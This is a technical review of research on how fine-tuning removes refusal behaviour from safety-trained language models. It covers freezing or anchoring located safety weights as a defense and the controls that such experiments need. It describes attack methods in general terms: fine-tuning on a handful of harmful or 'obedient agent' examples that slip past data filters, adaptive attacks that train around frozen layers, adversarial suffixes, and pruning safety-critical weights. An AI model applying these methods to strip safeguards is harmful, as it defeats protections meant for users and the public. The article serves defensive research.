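# Protecting located safety components during fine-tuning: what it shows about where refusal is stored in language models

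## Refusal, and how fine-tuning weakens it

Refusal is when a safety-trained language model declines a harmful request, such as a question about how to smuggle drugs onto a commercial flight. Developers put a lot of effort into this behavior, but much of it can disappear when someone fine-tunes the finished model, which means training it further on their own data. Researchers have located particular weights, layers and directions inside such models that appear to produce refusals, and several groups have built defenses that shield those parts during fine-tuning. Using these defenses also tests where refusal is stored, because if refusal depends on the located part, protecting that part should preserve it.

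### What safety training adds

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over billions of tokens of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage, including dangerous ones. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example answers (instruction tuning) and usually reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

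In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve released versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of 440 unsafe requests, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% and the finished Instruct model to 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 35.4% to 9.8%. The version that had gone through instruction tuning alone had lower rates than the finished model on both benchmarks, at 3.0% and 4.8%, so the model lost some safety during the developer's later training.

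A refusal usually has two parts, a statement ("I'm sorry, I can't help with that") and a rationale for it. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety training on each part. After training on only 256 safety examples containing both parts, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of the prompts in AdvBench, a list of plainly harmful instructions. It also complied with only 39% of a set of harmless questions worded to look dangerous. After training on the rationale alone, it still complied with 2% of the AdvBench prompts, but it answered 71% of the harmless questions. Part of what a model learns in safety training therefore seems to be a reaction to alarming words.

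Some released chat models rarely refuse harmful requests. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) dropped Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 from their experiments in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* because it refused only 16 to 18% of AdvBench prompts before any attack.

### Weights, activations, gradients and LoRA

A language model of this kind is a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer holds matrices of numbers, the weights, which training sets and which then stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the numbers that a layer computes for one particular prompt. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, write a layer in simplified form as

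$$y = f(Wh),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations coming in, $W$ is the weight matrix, $f$ is a fixed function applied to each entry, and $y$ is the list of activations going out to the next layer. The output $y$ can change because $W$ changed. It can also change while $W$ stays exactly as it was, because an earlier layer now sends a different $h$. A layer with untouched weights can therefore behave differently after fine-tuning.

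The list $h$ has thousands of entries and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a pattern of activation values that can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. For a direction $r$ of length one, the dot product $r \cdot h$ gives the amount of the pattern present in $h$. The refusal direction is a pattern that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

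Fine-tuning data consists of prompts $x$ paired with wanted answers $a$. The training loss is $L = -\log p(a \mid x)$, which is small when the model gives the wanted answer a high probability. The gradient $g$ of the loss has one entry per weight and tells how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. Each training step moves all the weights $\theta$ a short way against it:

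$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g,$$

with $\eta$ the learning rate. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Nothing in this loss concerns refusal unless the data happens to contain refusals, so ordinary fine-tuning has no reason to keep it. The defenses alter this procedure in different places. Freezing a weight sets its entry in $g$ to zero, a penalty adds a term to $L$, and projection removes part of $g$ or part of the finished change in the weights.

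Most people who fine-tune open models do not train every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each chosen matrix $W$ unchanged and trains a small addition to it, so that the layer uses $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, then $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. The rank $r$ is a small number such as 16, and is unrelated to the direction $r$ above. At rank 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers for this matrix instead of about 16.8 million. The addition $\Delta W = BA$ can respond to at most $r$ independent directions in the incoming activations and write to at most $r$ in the outgoing ones.

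### Harmful fine-tuning

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens refusal. The training data can contain harmful examples, or it can be entirely harmless and weaken refusal as a side effect. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated both in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo for five epochs on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which cost less than $0.20. A GPT-4 judge gave the worst score to 1.8% of the model's answers to 330 test requests before training and to 88.8% afterwards. Training Llama-2-7b-Chat on the same ten examples, for five gradient steps in total, raised the rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and training it on fifty examples raised it to 80.3%. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had generalized well beyond them.

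Fine-tuning also weakens refusal in newer models. Lee and colleagues trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on a hundred harmful examples for six models from four families. Each model's refusal rate on AdvBench fell from at least 91% to at most 6%. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B gave the same result, so the small size of a LoRA update offers no protection. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched over training settings for each of nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 models from 2025. They discarded any attack that made a model lose more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. On StrongREJECT, which rates how far an answer helps with a harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst remaining attack raised all 21 models above 0.74.

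Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal less than fine-tuning on harmful data does, and less predictably. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the share of answers given the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. They suggested that the model may simply forget its earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness, but didn't decide between the two. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tracked the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 1.5%. After twenty epochs, it was 14.5% for a model trained on school mathematics and 45.0% for one trained on database queries. Training on a hundred harmful examples raised it to 95.5% after five epochs.

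Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal in larger models too. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a substantial rise in harmfulness after a single epoch on Dolly, another ordinary instruction dataset, in models of up to 32 billion weights. Latif and colleagues compared VibeThinker-3B, a 2026 model trained for mathematical and other reasoning, with Qwen2.5-3B, the model its developers started from. They found that 15.4% of VibeThinker-3B's responses were unsafe, against 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B. This is weaker evidence than a controlled run, because a released model differs from the one it was built on in many respects at once.

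Controlled runs also give conflicting results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen3 models on harmless tasks with LoRA. Safety generally worsened in the first two epochs and then recovered. Qwen3-4B gave harmful responses to 27.0% of test requests at the start and 8.5% after training on mathematics, so harmless fine-tuning can help a model that began with weak safety. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, saw a steady rise in harmful responses on the same mathematics dataset. The two groups used different test requests and judges, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues stopped at five epochs. Either difference could explain the conflict.

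### Who controls the training

Companies such as OpenAI sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a dataset, the provider runs the training, and the customer can use the resulting model but never sees the weights. Zhang and colleagues assume this arrangement, in which an attacker can write any training data but cannot alter the loss or the training procedure. Customers may have slightly more control than that, since Qi and colleagues could also choose the number of epochs when they used OpenAI's service.

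A fine-tuning provider has simpler options than constraining parts of the model, and Qi and colleagues tried two. Screening the data worked poorly. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17 of their 100 harmful requests, and the fine-tuning service's built-in screening blocked none of the examples. A GPT-4 judge flagged all 100, but it missed all ten examples in another set, which contained nothing toxic and trained the model to act as an "absolutely obedient agent". Fine-tuning on those ten raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 87.3%. A filter for harmful content also can't be expected to catch benign data such as Alpaca. Mixing refusals into the customer's data worked better. Adding a hundred safety examples to a hundred harmful ones cut the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Constraints on the training itself are appealing because they don't depend on detecting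 bad data.

Hossain and colleagues point out that defenses applied during or after fine-tuning assume that a central party controls the process, and that nobody has this control once the weights are public. Anyone who downloads the model can run an ordinary training script without the frozen layer or penalty term. The defenses therefore realistically help providers, perhaps most of all those with honest customers. Lee and colleagues regard freezing as protection for someone whose data is a few percent harmful by accident. The lack of control over public weights does not affect experiments that use these defenses to study where refusal is stored, because the researcher runs the training and can keep the constraint in place.

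### Three measures of lost refusal

The attack success rate (ASR) is either the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse or the share that it answers harmfully, depending on how the study judges responses. Some studies search each response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count any response without one as a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues define ASR as failure to abstain from responding, but they score it with a classifier that decides whether the content is harmful.

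The harmfulness rating is a judge model's score from 1 to 5. In the version that Qi and colleagues devised, GPT-4 reads the developer's usage policy, the request, the response and a rubric. A 1 means that the model declined or steered away, and a 5 means that it carried out the request in full. Studies usually report the average, but a model that gives middling answers to everything can have the same average of 3 as one that refuses half the requests and fully obeys the rest. Qi and colleagues therefore also report the share of 5s, which is the figure in their results above.

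The harmful-response rate is the percentage of responses that a moderation model, often Meta's Llama Guard, labels harmful. Some papers, including one by Peng and colleagues, call their rates "harmful scores", which can be confused with the 1-to-5 rating.

Qi and colleagues scored the same GPT-3.5 Turbo answers with several tools. The table gives the percentage each tool counted as harmful before and after training. The starting values differ between the two runs because each used a different system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's message.

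| Scoring tool | Ten harmful examples | One epoch on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase found | 4.6 → 77.0 | 11.2 → 44.6 |
| GPT-4 rating of 5 | 1.8 → 88.8 | 5.5 → 31.8 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 0 → 10.3 | 0 → 1.8 |

The keyword count is lower than the GPT-4 judge's in one column and higher in the other, so no fixed correction converts one into the other. Individual cases show why. The keyword method counted one answer as a refusal because it contained the word "illegal", although it gave real smuggling advice. When asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, the model wrote one explaining that the evidence shows no link, and the keyword method counted it as harmful because it contained no apology.

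Lee and colleagues met the same problem on a larger scale. Their refusal patterns and Llama Guard disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 responses, and in 92% of those disagreements Llama Guard rated the response safe but it matched no refusal pattern. Fine-tuning makes the problem worse because it changes how a model phrases things. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses a model as judge because pattern matching undercounts the refusals of fine-tuned models, by an amount that varies from model to model. A study that relies on keywords may therefore overstate how much refusal a model has lost.

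Model judges also make mistakes. When Qi and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with those of human raters, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.54 on the five-point scale and 0.79 when they reduced the scale to harmful or not. Incoherent text causes larger errors. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, the model began to answer safety questions with single letters, many of which Llama Guard labeled unsafe. The most accurate version had a harmful-response rate of 48.7%, mostly because it could no longer hold a conversation.

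Percentages from different studies therefore cannot be compared directly, and Latif and colleagues warn against comparing percentages from different judges even within their own experiments. Comparing a defended model with an undefended one is much more reliable when both faced the same requests and the same judge, though the choice of requests can still determine which model looks safer. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, it was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of requests with unmistakably harmful intent, with Llama Guard as the judge both times.

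## What protecting a component can and cannot prove

Researchers who locate refusal in some part of a model can mean at least four different things by it:

- Deleting the part destroys refusal (the removal claim).
- Nothing outside the part contributes to refusal (the exclusivity claim).
- Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal by changing this part (the route claim).
- No change elsewhere in the network can cheaply defeat refusal (the no-bypass claim).

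To test the removal claim, a researcher deletes the part and checks whether the model still refuses. To test the route and no-bypass claims, the researcher anchors the part, keeping it close to its original state while the model trains on new data. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, say that deleting, rescaling or freezing a "safety region" should change how the model handles harmful requests, a criterion that covers both kinds of test. But the two tests can give conflicting results for the same model. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, ended refusal in a Llama 2 model by deleting under 3% of its weights, yet freezing a much larger share gave little protection against fine-tuning.

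### Deleting the part

Wei and colleagues scored every weight in Llama-2-7B-Chat by estimating how much the loss on a set of refusals would change if that weight were set to zero. They scored the weights again on ordinary instructions, then deleted those that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Deleting less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate on AdvBench prompts from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six standard tasks fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.5. Three of those tasks offer two options and three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.38, and the drop in ability is larger than the raw scores make it look.

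Skipping the second scoring and deleting the weights that ranked highest for refusal also stopped the model from refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 0.35. A model reduced to guessing can't refuse properly either, so this result is weak evidence of where refusal was stored. Deleting a random tenth of the weights also made the model less safe and lowered its accuracy to below 0.5. A removal experiment therefore needs an accuracy check and a comparison with random deletions.

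Removal can also reduce refusal only partly. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT into two components and switches off features aligned with each. These features are patterns that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a layer's activations. Switching off 250 features aligned with one component cut refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 55%, while switching off random features made no difference. The model still refused every prompt in another group, which was about the model itself. Switching off 250 features aligned with the other component cut refusals of these self-reference prompts to 35% but left refusals of harmful prompts at 95%. So the refusal direction seems to combine at least two mechanisms. However, the 35% comes from a classifier that looks for refusal phrases, and a model acting as judge found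 that most of the change was from outright refusals to softer deflections.

Removal experiments cannot show that refusal is stored only in the located component. Wei and colleagues describe refusal as a series of steps in which the model understands the request, recognizes the harmful intent and then formulates an answer that declines. Disabling any one step would end refusal, so removing any of several different components could have the same effect.

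Backup features cause the opposite problem. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched for small sets of features whose deletion makes a model comply with a harmful request. In Llama-3.1-8B they found 110 such features, and deleting them worked on about 600 of 861 prompts. Of the 110, 77 were inactive on the prompts for which they supposedly mattered, but when the researchers left these 77 alone, the deletion worked on only 372 prompts. Since deleting an inactive feature should do nothing by itself, they concluded that inactive features become active when others are deleted. The smaller Gemma-2-2B showed the same pattern, with 1,656 inactive features out of 2,538. An analysis that looks only at active features would therefore miss part of what can produce refusal.

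A developer can also build in backups on purpose. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that repeatedly suppresses the model's earlier refusal directions and teaches it to refuse without them, so that it acquires several directions, each able to trigger refusal alone. The model would then still refuse if any single direction were deleted, so every one of them would fail the removal test.

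### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let a model's refusal margin be

$$m = a + b,$$

where $a$ is the located part and $b$ is everything else, and let the model refuse when $m$ is above 0. At the start $a = 3$ and $b = 0$. Deleting $a$ leaves $m = 0$ and ends refusal, and $b$ contributes nothing, so the removal and exclusivity claims are both true. Now freeze $a$ and train the model on harmful examples until $b$ has fallen to −4. The margin is $3 - 4 = -1$, and the model complies although $a$ is still 3. The change in $b$ is a bypass route, a change elsewhere in the network that makes the model comply while the located component stays intact. So the no-bypass claim can be false even when the localization is perfect.

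The speed of training matters as well. Suppose each training step lowers every part that is free to move by 0.5. The margin then develops like this:

| Training steps | Nothing frozen | $a$ frozen | $b$ frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −5 | −1 | −1 |

Freezing $b$, which carries no refusal, protects the model exactly as well as freezing $a$, because either constraint halves the number of parts that can move. A researcher who stops at step 4 sees only that the unprotected model complies and the model with $a$ frozen refuses, and may wrongly conclude that refusal survived because the component storing it was protected. Freezing $b$ serves as a random control, which applies the same constraint to randomly chosen weights or directions of equal size.

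The result would be different if $b$ were hard to train and fell by only 0.1 per step. Without any constraint, the margin would reach 0 at step 5. Freezing $b$ would delay this to step 6, and freezing $a$ would delay it to step 30. That gap would be good evidence for the route claim, because ordinary training reduces the margin mostly through $a$. It would still be weak evidence for the no-bypass claim, because an attacker who knows that $a$ is frozen can raise the learning rate on $b$ fivefold and bring the margin to 0 in six steps.

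In real networks, a change can override a behavior from somewhere other than where it seems to be stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* for facts, such as the city that the Space Needle is in. They worked with 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. To locate a fact, they scrambled the subject of the prompt and restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the right answer back. They then used an editing method to overwrite the fact at various layers. The average edit scored above 96% of the maximum possible at every layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and knowing where the fact had been located added only 0.1 percentage points. The study shows that finding where something is stored and finding where training can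 change it are separate problems, but it tested facts in a model that predates today's chat models, so it doesn't establish that refusal behaves the same way.

### Reading the outcomes

The table below gives the possible results of an anchoring experiment. The anchor or random control "holds" if the model still refuses after fine-tuning with it in place. The table applies only when the same fine-tuning makes an unconstrained model comply, since otherwise there is nothing to protect against.

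| Anchor | Random control | Anchored model learns the new task | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Fails | Yes | The route claim, and also the no-bypass claim for attacks of this strength if the attacker knew about the anchor |
| Holds | Holds | Yes | Neither claim, because any constraint of this size protects refusal against this training |
| Holds | Fails | No | Neither claim, because the anchor may have blocked learning in general |
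| Holds | Holds | No | Neither claim, because the constraints stop the model from learning much at all |
| Fails | Fails | Yes | A bypass route exists, or the located component is incomplete |
| Fails | Holds | Yes | Evidence against the route claim, because this training did more damage through the random part |
| Fails | Either | No | Little, because the training may have damaged the model as a whole |

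A failed anchor doesn't refute the route claim, even when the model learns the task. In the version of the example where $b$ trains slowly, ordinary fine-tuning works mainly through $a$, but the model still ends up complying when $a$ is frozen. Researchers have to examine the unconstrained model to find out what unconstrained training did. A failed anchor doesn't count against the removal claim either.

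The anchor may also have covered the wrong weights. Li and colleagues ran four published methods for finding safety regions on ten different sets of harmful requests. For each method, they measured overlap as the number of components selected in all ten runs divided by the number selected in at least one. The overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72 in most cases, but only 0.01 for one method on a Mistral model, and they could not get another method to identify a unique set of layers. After they removed components that also matter for ordinary tasks, the overlap fell to between 0.08 and 0.37 in nearly all cases. They take the low overlap as a sign that the methods find patterns specific to each dataset.

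Their measure is strict, however. If each run had picked 3% of the weights at random, the overlap across ten runs would have been practically zero, so the methods are finding something the datasets share. A single unusual dataset can also lower the overlap. Li and colleagues drew nine of the ten datasets from one source and the tenth from another. For one method that selects neurons, the overlap fell by 3.3% when the last dataset added was one of the nine, and by 23.7% when it was the one from the other source. *NeST* (2026), which locates safety neurons with a different method, reports much more stability. Its selections for two Llama models overlapped by 90.5% and 87.6% when only the random seed changed, and they stayed largely the same across sets of harmful prompts. The overlap across seeds was lower for Qwen 2.5 and Phi models, at 63% to 74%. These methods probably find a real region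 with uncertain edges, and an anchor that misses the edges leaves part of the region free to change.

Freezing a layer's weights can also give incomplete protection, because the layer can still receive different inputs. Refusal may therefore disappear along the direction the freeze was meant to protect.

### Why an anchor can hold for the wrong reason

Almost any constraint on training slows learning, including the learning of harmful behavior. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) reports the average attack success rate (ASR) and mathematics accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on school mathematics, for eight frozen shares between 1% and 50%. Freezing half gave the lowest ASR (5.1%) and the lowest accuracy (37.8%), while freezing 30% gave the highest of each (8.1% and 40.4%). These differences are small and could partly be noise, but they are what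 we would expect if freezing worked partly by limiting learning. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that removing larger parts of an update reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together, whether they removed supposed safety directions or random ones.

The attack may also be too weak to expose a bypass route. Wang and Veitch (2025) show how a weak intervention can mislead in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, units that move information between tokens. They used simple classifiers to find the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads had much less effect. The difference was highly significant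 ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), which looks like strong evidence that the 16 heads are special.

They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, and random sets often did as well as the chosen one. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, and none of the five had scored well on the classifiers. The chosen heads had looked special because the original edit was far from the best available. An anchoring experiment can mislead in the same way. A short or gentle fine-tuning run may fail to remove refusal when the located part is protected but succeed when a random part is protected, even though a stronger run would succeed in both cases.

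Some training procedures combine an anchor with safety data, such as refusals or harmful prompts. This data can preserve much of a model's refusal even without an anchor, as in Qi and colleagues' experiment with mixed-in safety examples. If a defense uses both, the researcher needs a run with the same data and no anchor to know which of them helped.

Finally, a fine-tuned model may look safe because it has become less capable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should measure safety against a specific capability goal, since practitioners choose training settings to do well on a task. They point out that the evaluations of two widely cited defenses, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, used different trained layers, learning rates, numbers of epochs, harmful questions and judges. They tested SafeLoRA, which projects a finished LoRA update into a supposed safety subspace, on tasks with checkable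 answers. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

| Training task | Version | Task accuracy | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Before training | 45.9 | 5.1 |
| | Ordinary LoRA, most accurate | 68.5 | 6.9 |
| | SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7 | 2.5 |
| | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8 | 3.2 |
| Science questions | Before training | 48.1 | 5.1 |
| | Ordinary LoRA, most accurate | 74.1 | 3.6 |
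| | SafeLoRA, safest | 67.7 | 3.3 |
| | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 69.9 | 6.7 |

The safest SafeLoRA model for mathematics had learned very little mathematics. The most accurate one nearly matched ordinary LoRA's accuracy and gave fewer than half as many harmful responses, so its safety gain didn't come only from learning less. For science, the most accurate SafeLoRA model was both less accurate and more harmful than ordinary LoRA. Some of these rows also report the safest version of a defended model, which makes the defense look safer than it is if the same test questions were used both to pick that version and to measure its safety.

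Lost capability can distort the results in the other direction, as it did for the Qwen3-4B model that answered safety questions with single letters. The most accurate SafeLoRA version of that model had a harmful-response rate of 5.8%, against 48.7% for ordinary LoRA, but much of the difference probably comes from the SafeLoRA version still being able to hold a conversation, not from greater safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model (they used GPT-2), because incoherent answers tend to have high perplexity.

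### What a fair test needs

The minimum is a random control, equal task performance, several training lengths and an adaptive attack.

The random control should constrain as many weights or directions as the anchor does, and it should be repeated with several random draws, since a single draw may be unrepresentative. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) is a useful example, though it studies freezing in general rather than safety. It compares random choice with five other selection rules in five models, freezing 20%, 35.2% or 50% of each feed-forward weight matrix. In another comparison, it uses 27 random seeds, checks that the models learn the new task and corrects for the number of comparisons.

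Comparing a located component with a random one of equal size may still not be enough. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the strongest directions in an alignment update affected both useful and harmful learning more than random directions did. Protecting a located component could therefore preserve refusal better than protecting a random one because the located component matters more for everything. A second control that protects the parts most important to ordinary tasks would help rule this out.

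To equalize task performance, researchers can compare models at the same accuracy on the new task, even if the models took different numbers of steps to reach it. If the anchored model never reaches that accuracy, the comparison should use a lower one that both models reach. In the constructed example, this means measuring how much of the new task each version has learned when its margin falls to 0. An anchor that doubles both the steps needed to defeat refusal and the steps needed to learn the task only delays the loss of refusal.

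A result at one training length can reverse at another, as it does between steps 4 and 8 of the example. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw that even harmless fine-tuning can lower safety in early epochs and restore it later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) lists earlier studies of safeguards for open models by the largest number of fine-tuning steps each tried, but warns that even this comparison is rough because the models, data and batch sizes differ. Reporting the whole curve of refusal against training steps avoids much of the problem of relying on one length.

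An adaptive attack is fine-tuning chosen with knowledge of the defense. For example, the attacker can train other layers harder if one layer is frozen, or look for data that lowers refusal along other directions if the defense puts a penalty on one. The search over training settings in TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, is a good starting point because it already screens out attacks that ruin the model, but it would need to add attacks aimed at the particular anchor. Default fine-tuning is the right test of the route claim because that claim concerns ordinary training. The no-bypass claim concerns every change within an attacker's means, so no finite set of attacks can prove it. Experiments can only raise the known difficulty of a bypass, which researchers can measure in examples, training steps and lost ability.

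## Freezing the weights and layers that carry refusal

Freezing, the strictest kind of anchoring, keeps the chosen weights fixed while the rest of the model trains as usual. Researchers have frozen single weights, neurons and whole layers, and have reached opposite conclusions. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Wei and colleagues found that freezing barely helps, while Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, found that it preserves much of the model's safety.

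### Scoring weights one at a time

Wei and colleagues first needed to rank the model's weights by their importance for refusal. They gave the model 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, collected its refusals, and sampled 128 pairs of instruction and refusal. They then gave each weight $W_{ij}$ a SNIP score, a measure that comes from work on shrinking networks by deleting weights:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \operatorname{mean}_{x}\left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

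Here $L(x)$ is the loss on refusal example $x$. Setting a weight to zero changes it by its whole value, so the weight times its gradient estimates how much the loss would change. A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 3 scores 0.06, while a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.005. Taking the absolute value before averaging keeps the effects from canceling when a weight helps the model refuse one request and hinders it on another.

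To leave out the weights that also matter for ordinary text, Wei and colleagues took a set difference:

$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{safety}}(q) - S^{\text{utility}}(p)$$

The first set holds the top $q$ percent of weights in each matrix row by refusal score, and the second holds the top $p$ percent by score on ordinary instructions. With $p$ and $q$ both at 5, 2.41% of the weights are in the first set but not the second, so about half of the top refusal weights are also top weights for ordinary instructions. Deleting this 2.41% raised the attack success rate (ASR) on plain harmful requests to 92%.

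Smaller deletions left the model refusing most plain requests but made it easy to trick. In the 13-billion-weight version, deleting 0.93% of the weights raised the attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests to only 16%. The ASR was 92% when an attacker appended an adversarial suffix, which is text optimized to make models comply. These suffixes had never worked on the intact model. After the deletion, average accuracy on ordinary tasks was 0.60.

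Wei and colleagues call the weights they select "neurons", but a neuron normally means a unit of a layer together with its thousands of incoming weights. Li and Kim point this out after examining the paper and its code. The difference matters for freezing because if 10% of a neuron's 4,096 incoming weights are fixed, the other 3,686 can still change what the neuron responds to.

The SNIP score also has a drawback for choosing which weights to freeze, because it estimates the effect of deleting a weight and fine-tuning only changes weights. A weight near zero scores near zero however steep its gradient, because deleting it would change almost nothing, but training can still push it far from zero. Freezing the top-scoring weights therefore leaves unfrozen many weights that have little effect now but could have a large one after training.

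### How much freezing these weights helps

Wei and colleagues then froze the weights with the highest refusal scores and fine-tuned the model on 10, 50 or 100 examples that they describe as coming from Alpaca. They measured the ASR on 100 AdvBench prompts by checking the responses for refusal phrases. The table gives the results in percent.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
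|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 9.61 | 52 | 92 | 94 |
| 19.22 | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 28.83 | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48.05 | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67.27 | 23 | 85 | 89 |

The odd percentages are 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70 multiplied by 0.961. This model's 32 layers hold about 96.1% of its weights, and the rest are in the tables that turn tokens into activations and back. So the experiment probably froze the top 10% to 70% of each matrix inside the layers. Even in the last row, about 2.2 billion weights could still change.

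The second row is the most direct test of the located component. Wei and colleagues ranked the weights by refusal score without removing the ones that matter for ordinary text, so the top 10% should contain nearly all of the 2.41% whose deletion ended refusal. Freezing that 10% made no difference at any of the three training sizes. The model complied even though the weights that refusal needs in the original model were unchanged.

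In the remaining rows, the ASR fell roughly in proportion to the share of weights frozen. A proportional decline from 53% would give 38% with 28.83% frozen, which matches the measured value, and 17% with 67.27% frozen, where the measured value was 23%. If training on ten examples weakened refusal mainly through the highest-ranked weights, freezing the first tenth should have helped most and freezing the rest should have added little. We would expect the proportional decline if freezing the same share of weights slowed training by about the same amount, whichever weights they were.

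With 100 test prompts, each percentage has a sampling error of up to 5 points. The steady decline in the first column is convincing, but the small drops in the last row of the other two columns could be noise. After fine-tuning on 100 examples with two-thirds of its weights frozen, the model still complied with 89% of harmful requests.

Wei and colleagues used random weights as a comparison when deleting weights, but neither the main text nor the appendices include a run with random weights frozen. They also don't report how well the frozen models learned the training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether freezing the safety-ranked weights helped more than freezing others would have. It is still good evidence against the no-bypass claim. The only other explanation is that the component was incomplete, and a component that is still incomplete at 67% of the weights is hardly localized.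 Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

They found refusal in directions as well as in single weights. Each matrix can write to 4,096 independent directions, and deleting at most six of these per matrix raised the plain ASR to 71%, with accuracy at 0.58. They did not try to freeze these directions, because their method gives no easy way to do so. A 2026 defense described below does something similar by changing coordinates.

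### Freezing whole neurons

Li and Kim start from a hypothesis about safety training. They propose that it mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and that so simple a choice should need only a small part of the network. They score whole neurons in the feed-forward blocks, and the corresponding channels in the attention blocks. In simplified form, the score of neuron $j$ is

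$$I_j = \operatorname{Var}(X_j)\cdot\lVert B_{:,j}\rVert^2,$$

where $X_j$ is the neuron's activation across a set of sample prompts and $B_{:,j}$ is the column of weights that carries its output onward. A neuron scores high if its activation varies a lot between prompts and the following matrix gives it large weights. A neuron that always has the same activation can't help distinguish one prompt from another.

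They computed this score on refusals and on ordinary instructions, using the same kinds of data as Wei and colleagues. After standardizing the scores within each layer, they ranked neurons across the whole model by the refusal score minus the ordinary score. Deletion experiments then sorted the units of Llama-2-7B-Chat into four groups:

- Safety-critical units (1.3%), whose deletion harms safety but hardly affects ordinary ability.
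- Utility-critical units (13.3%), whose deletion ruins ordinary ability.
- Redundant units (14.8%), whose deletion changes little.
- Complex units (the remaining 71%), which contribute to both safety and ordinary ability.

The removal result is cleaner than the one from Wei and colleagues. Deleting the safety-critical 1.3% of units raised the ASR from 18% to 84% without a system prompt and from 3% to 19% with one, while average accuracy fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, deleting 1.4% of the units raised the ASR with a system prompt from 2% to 80% and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

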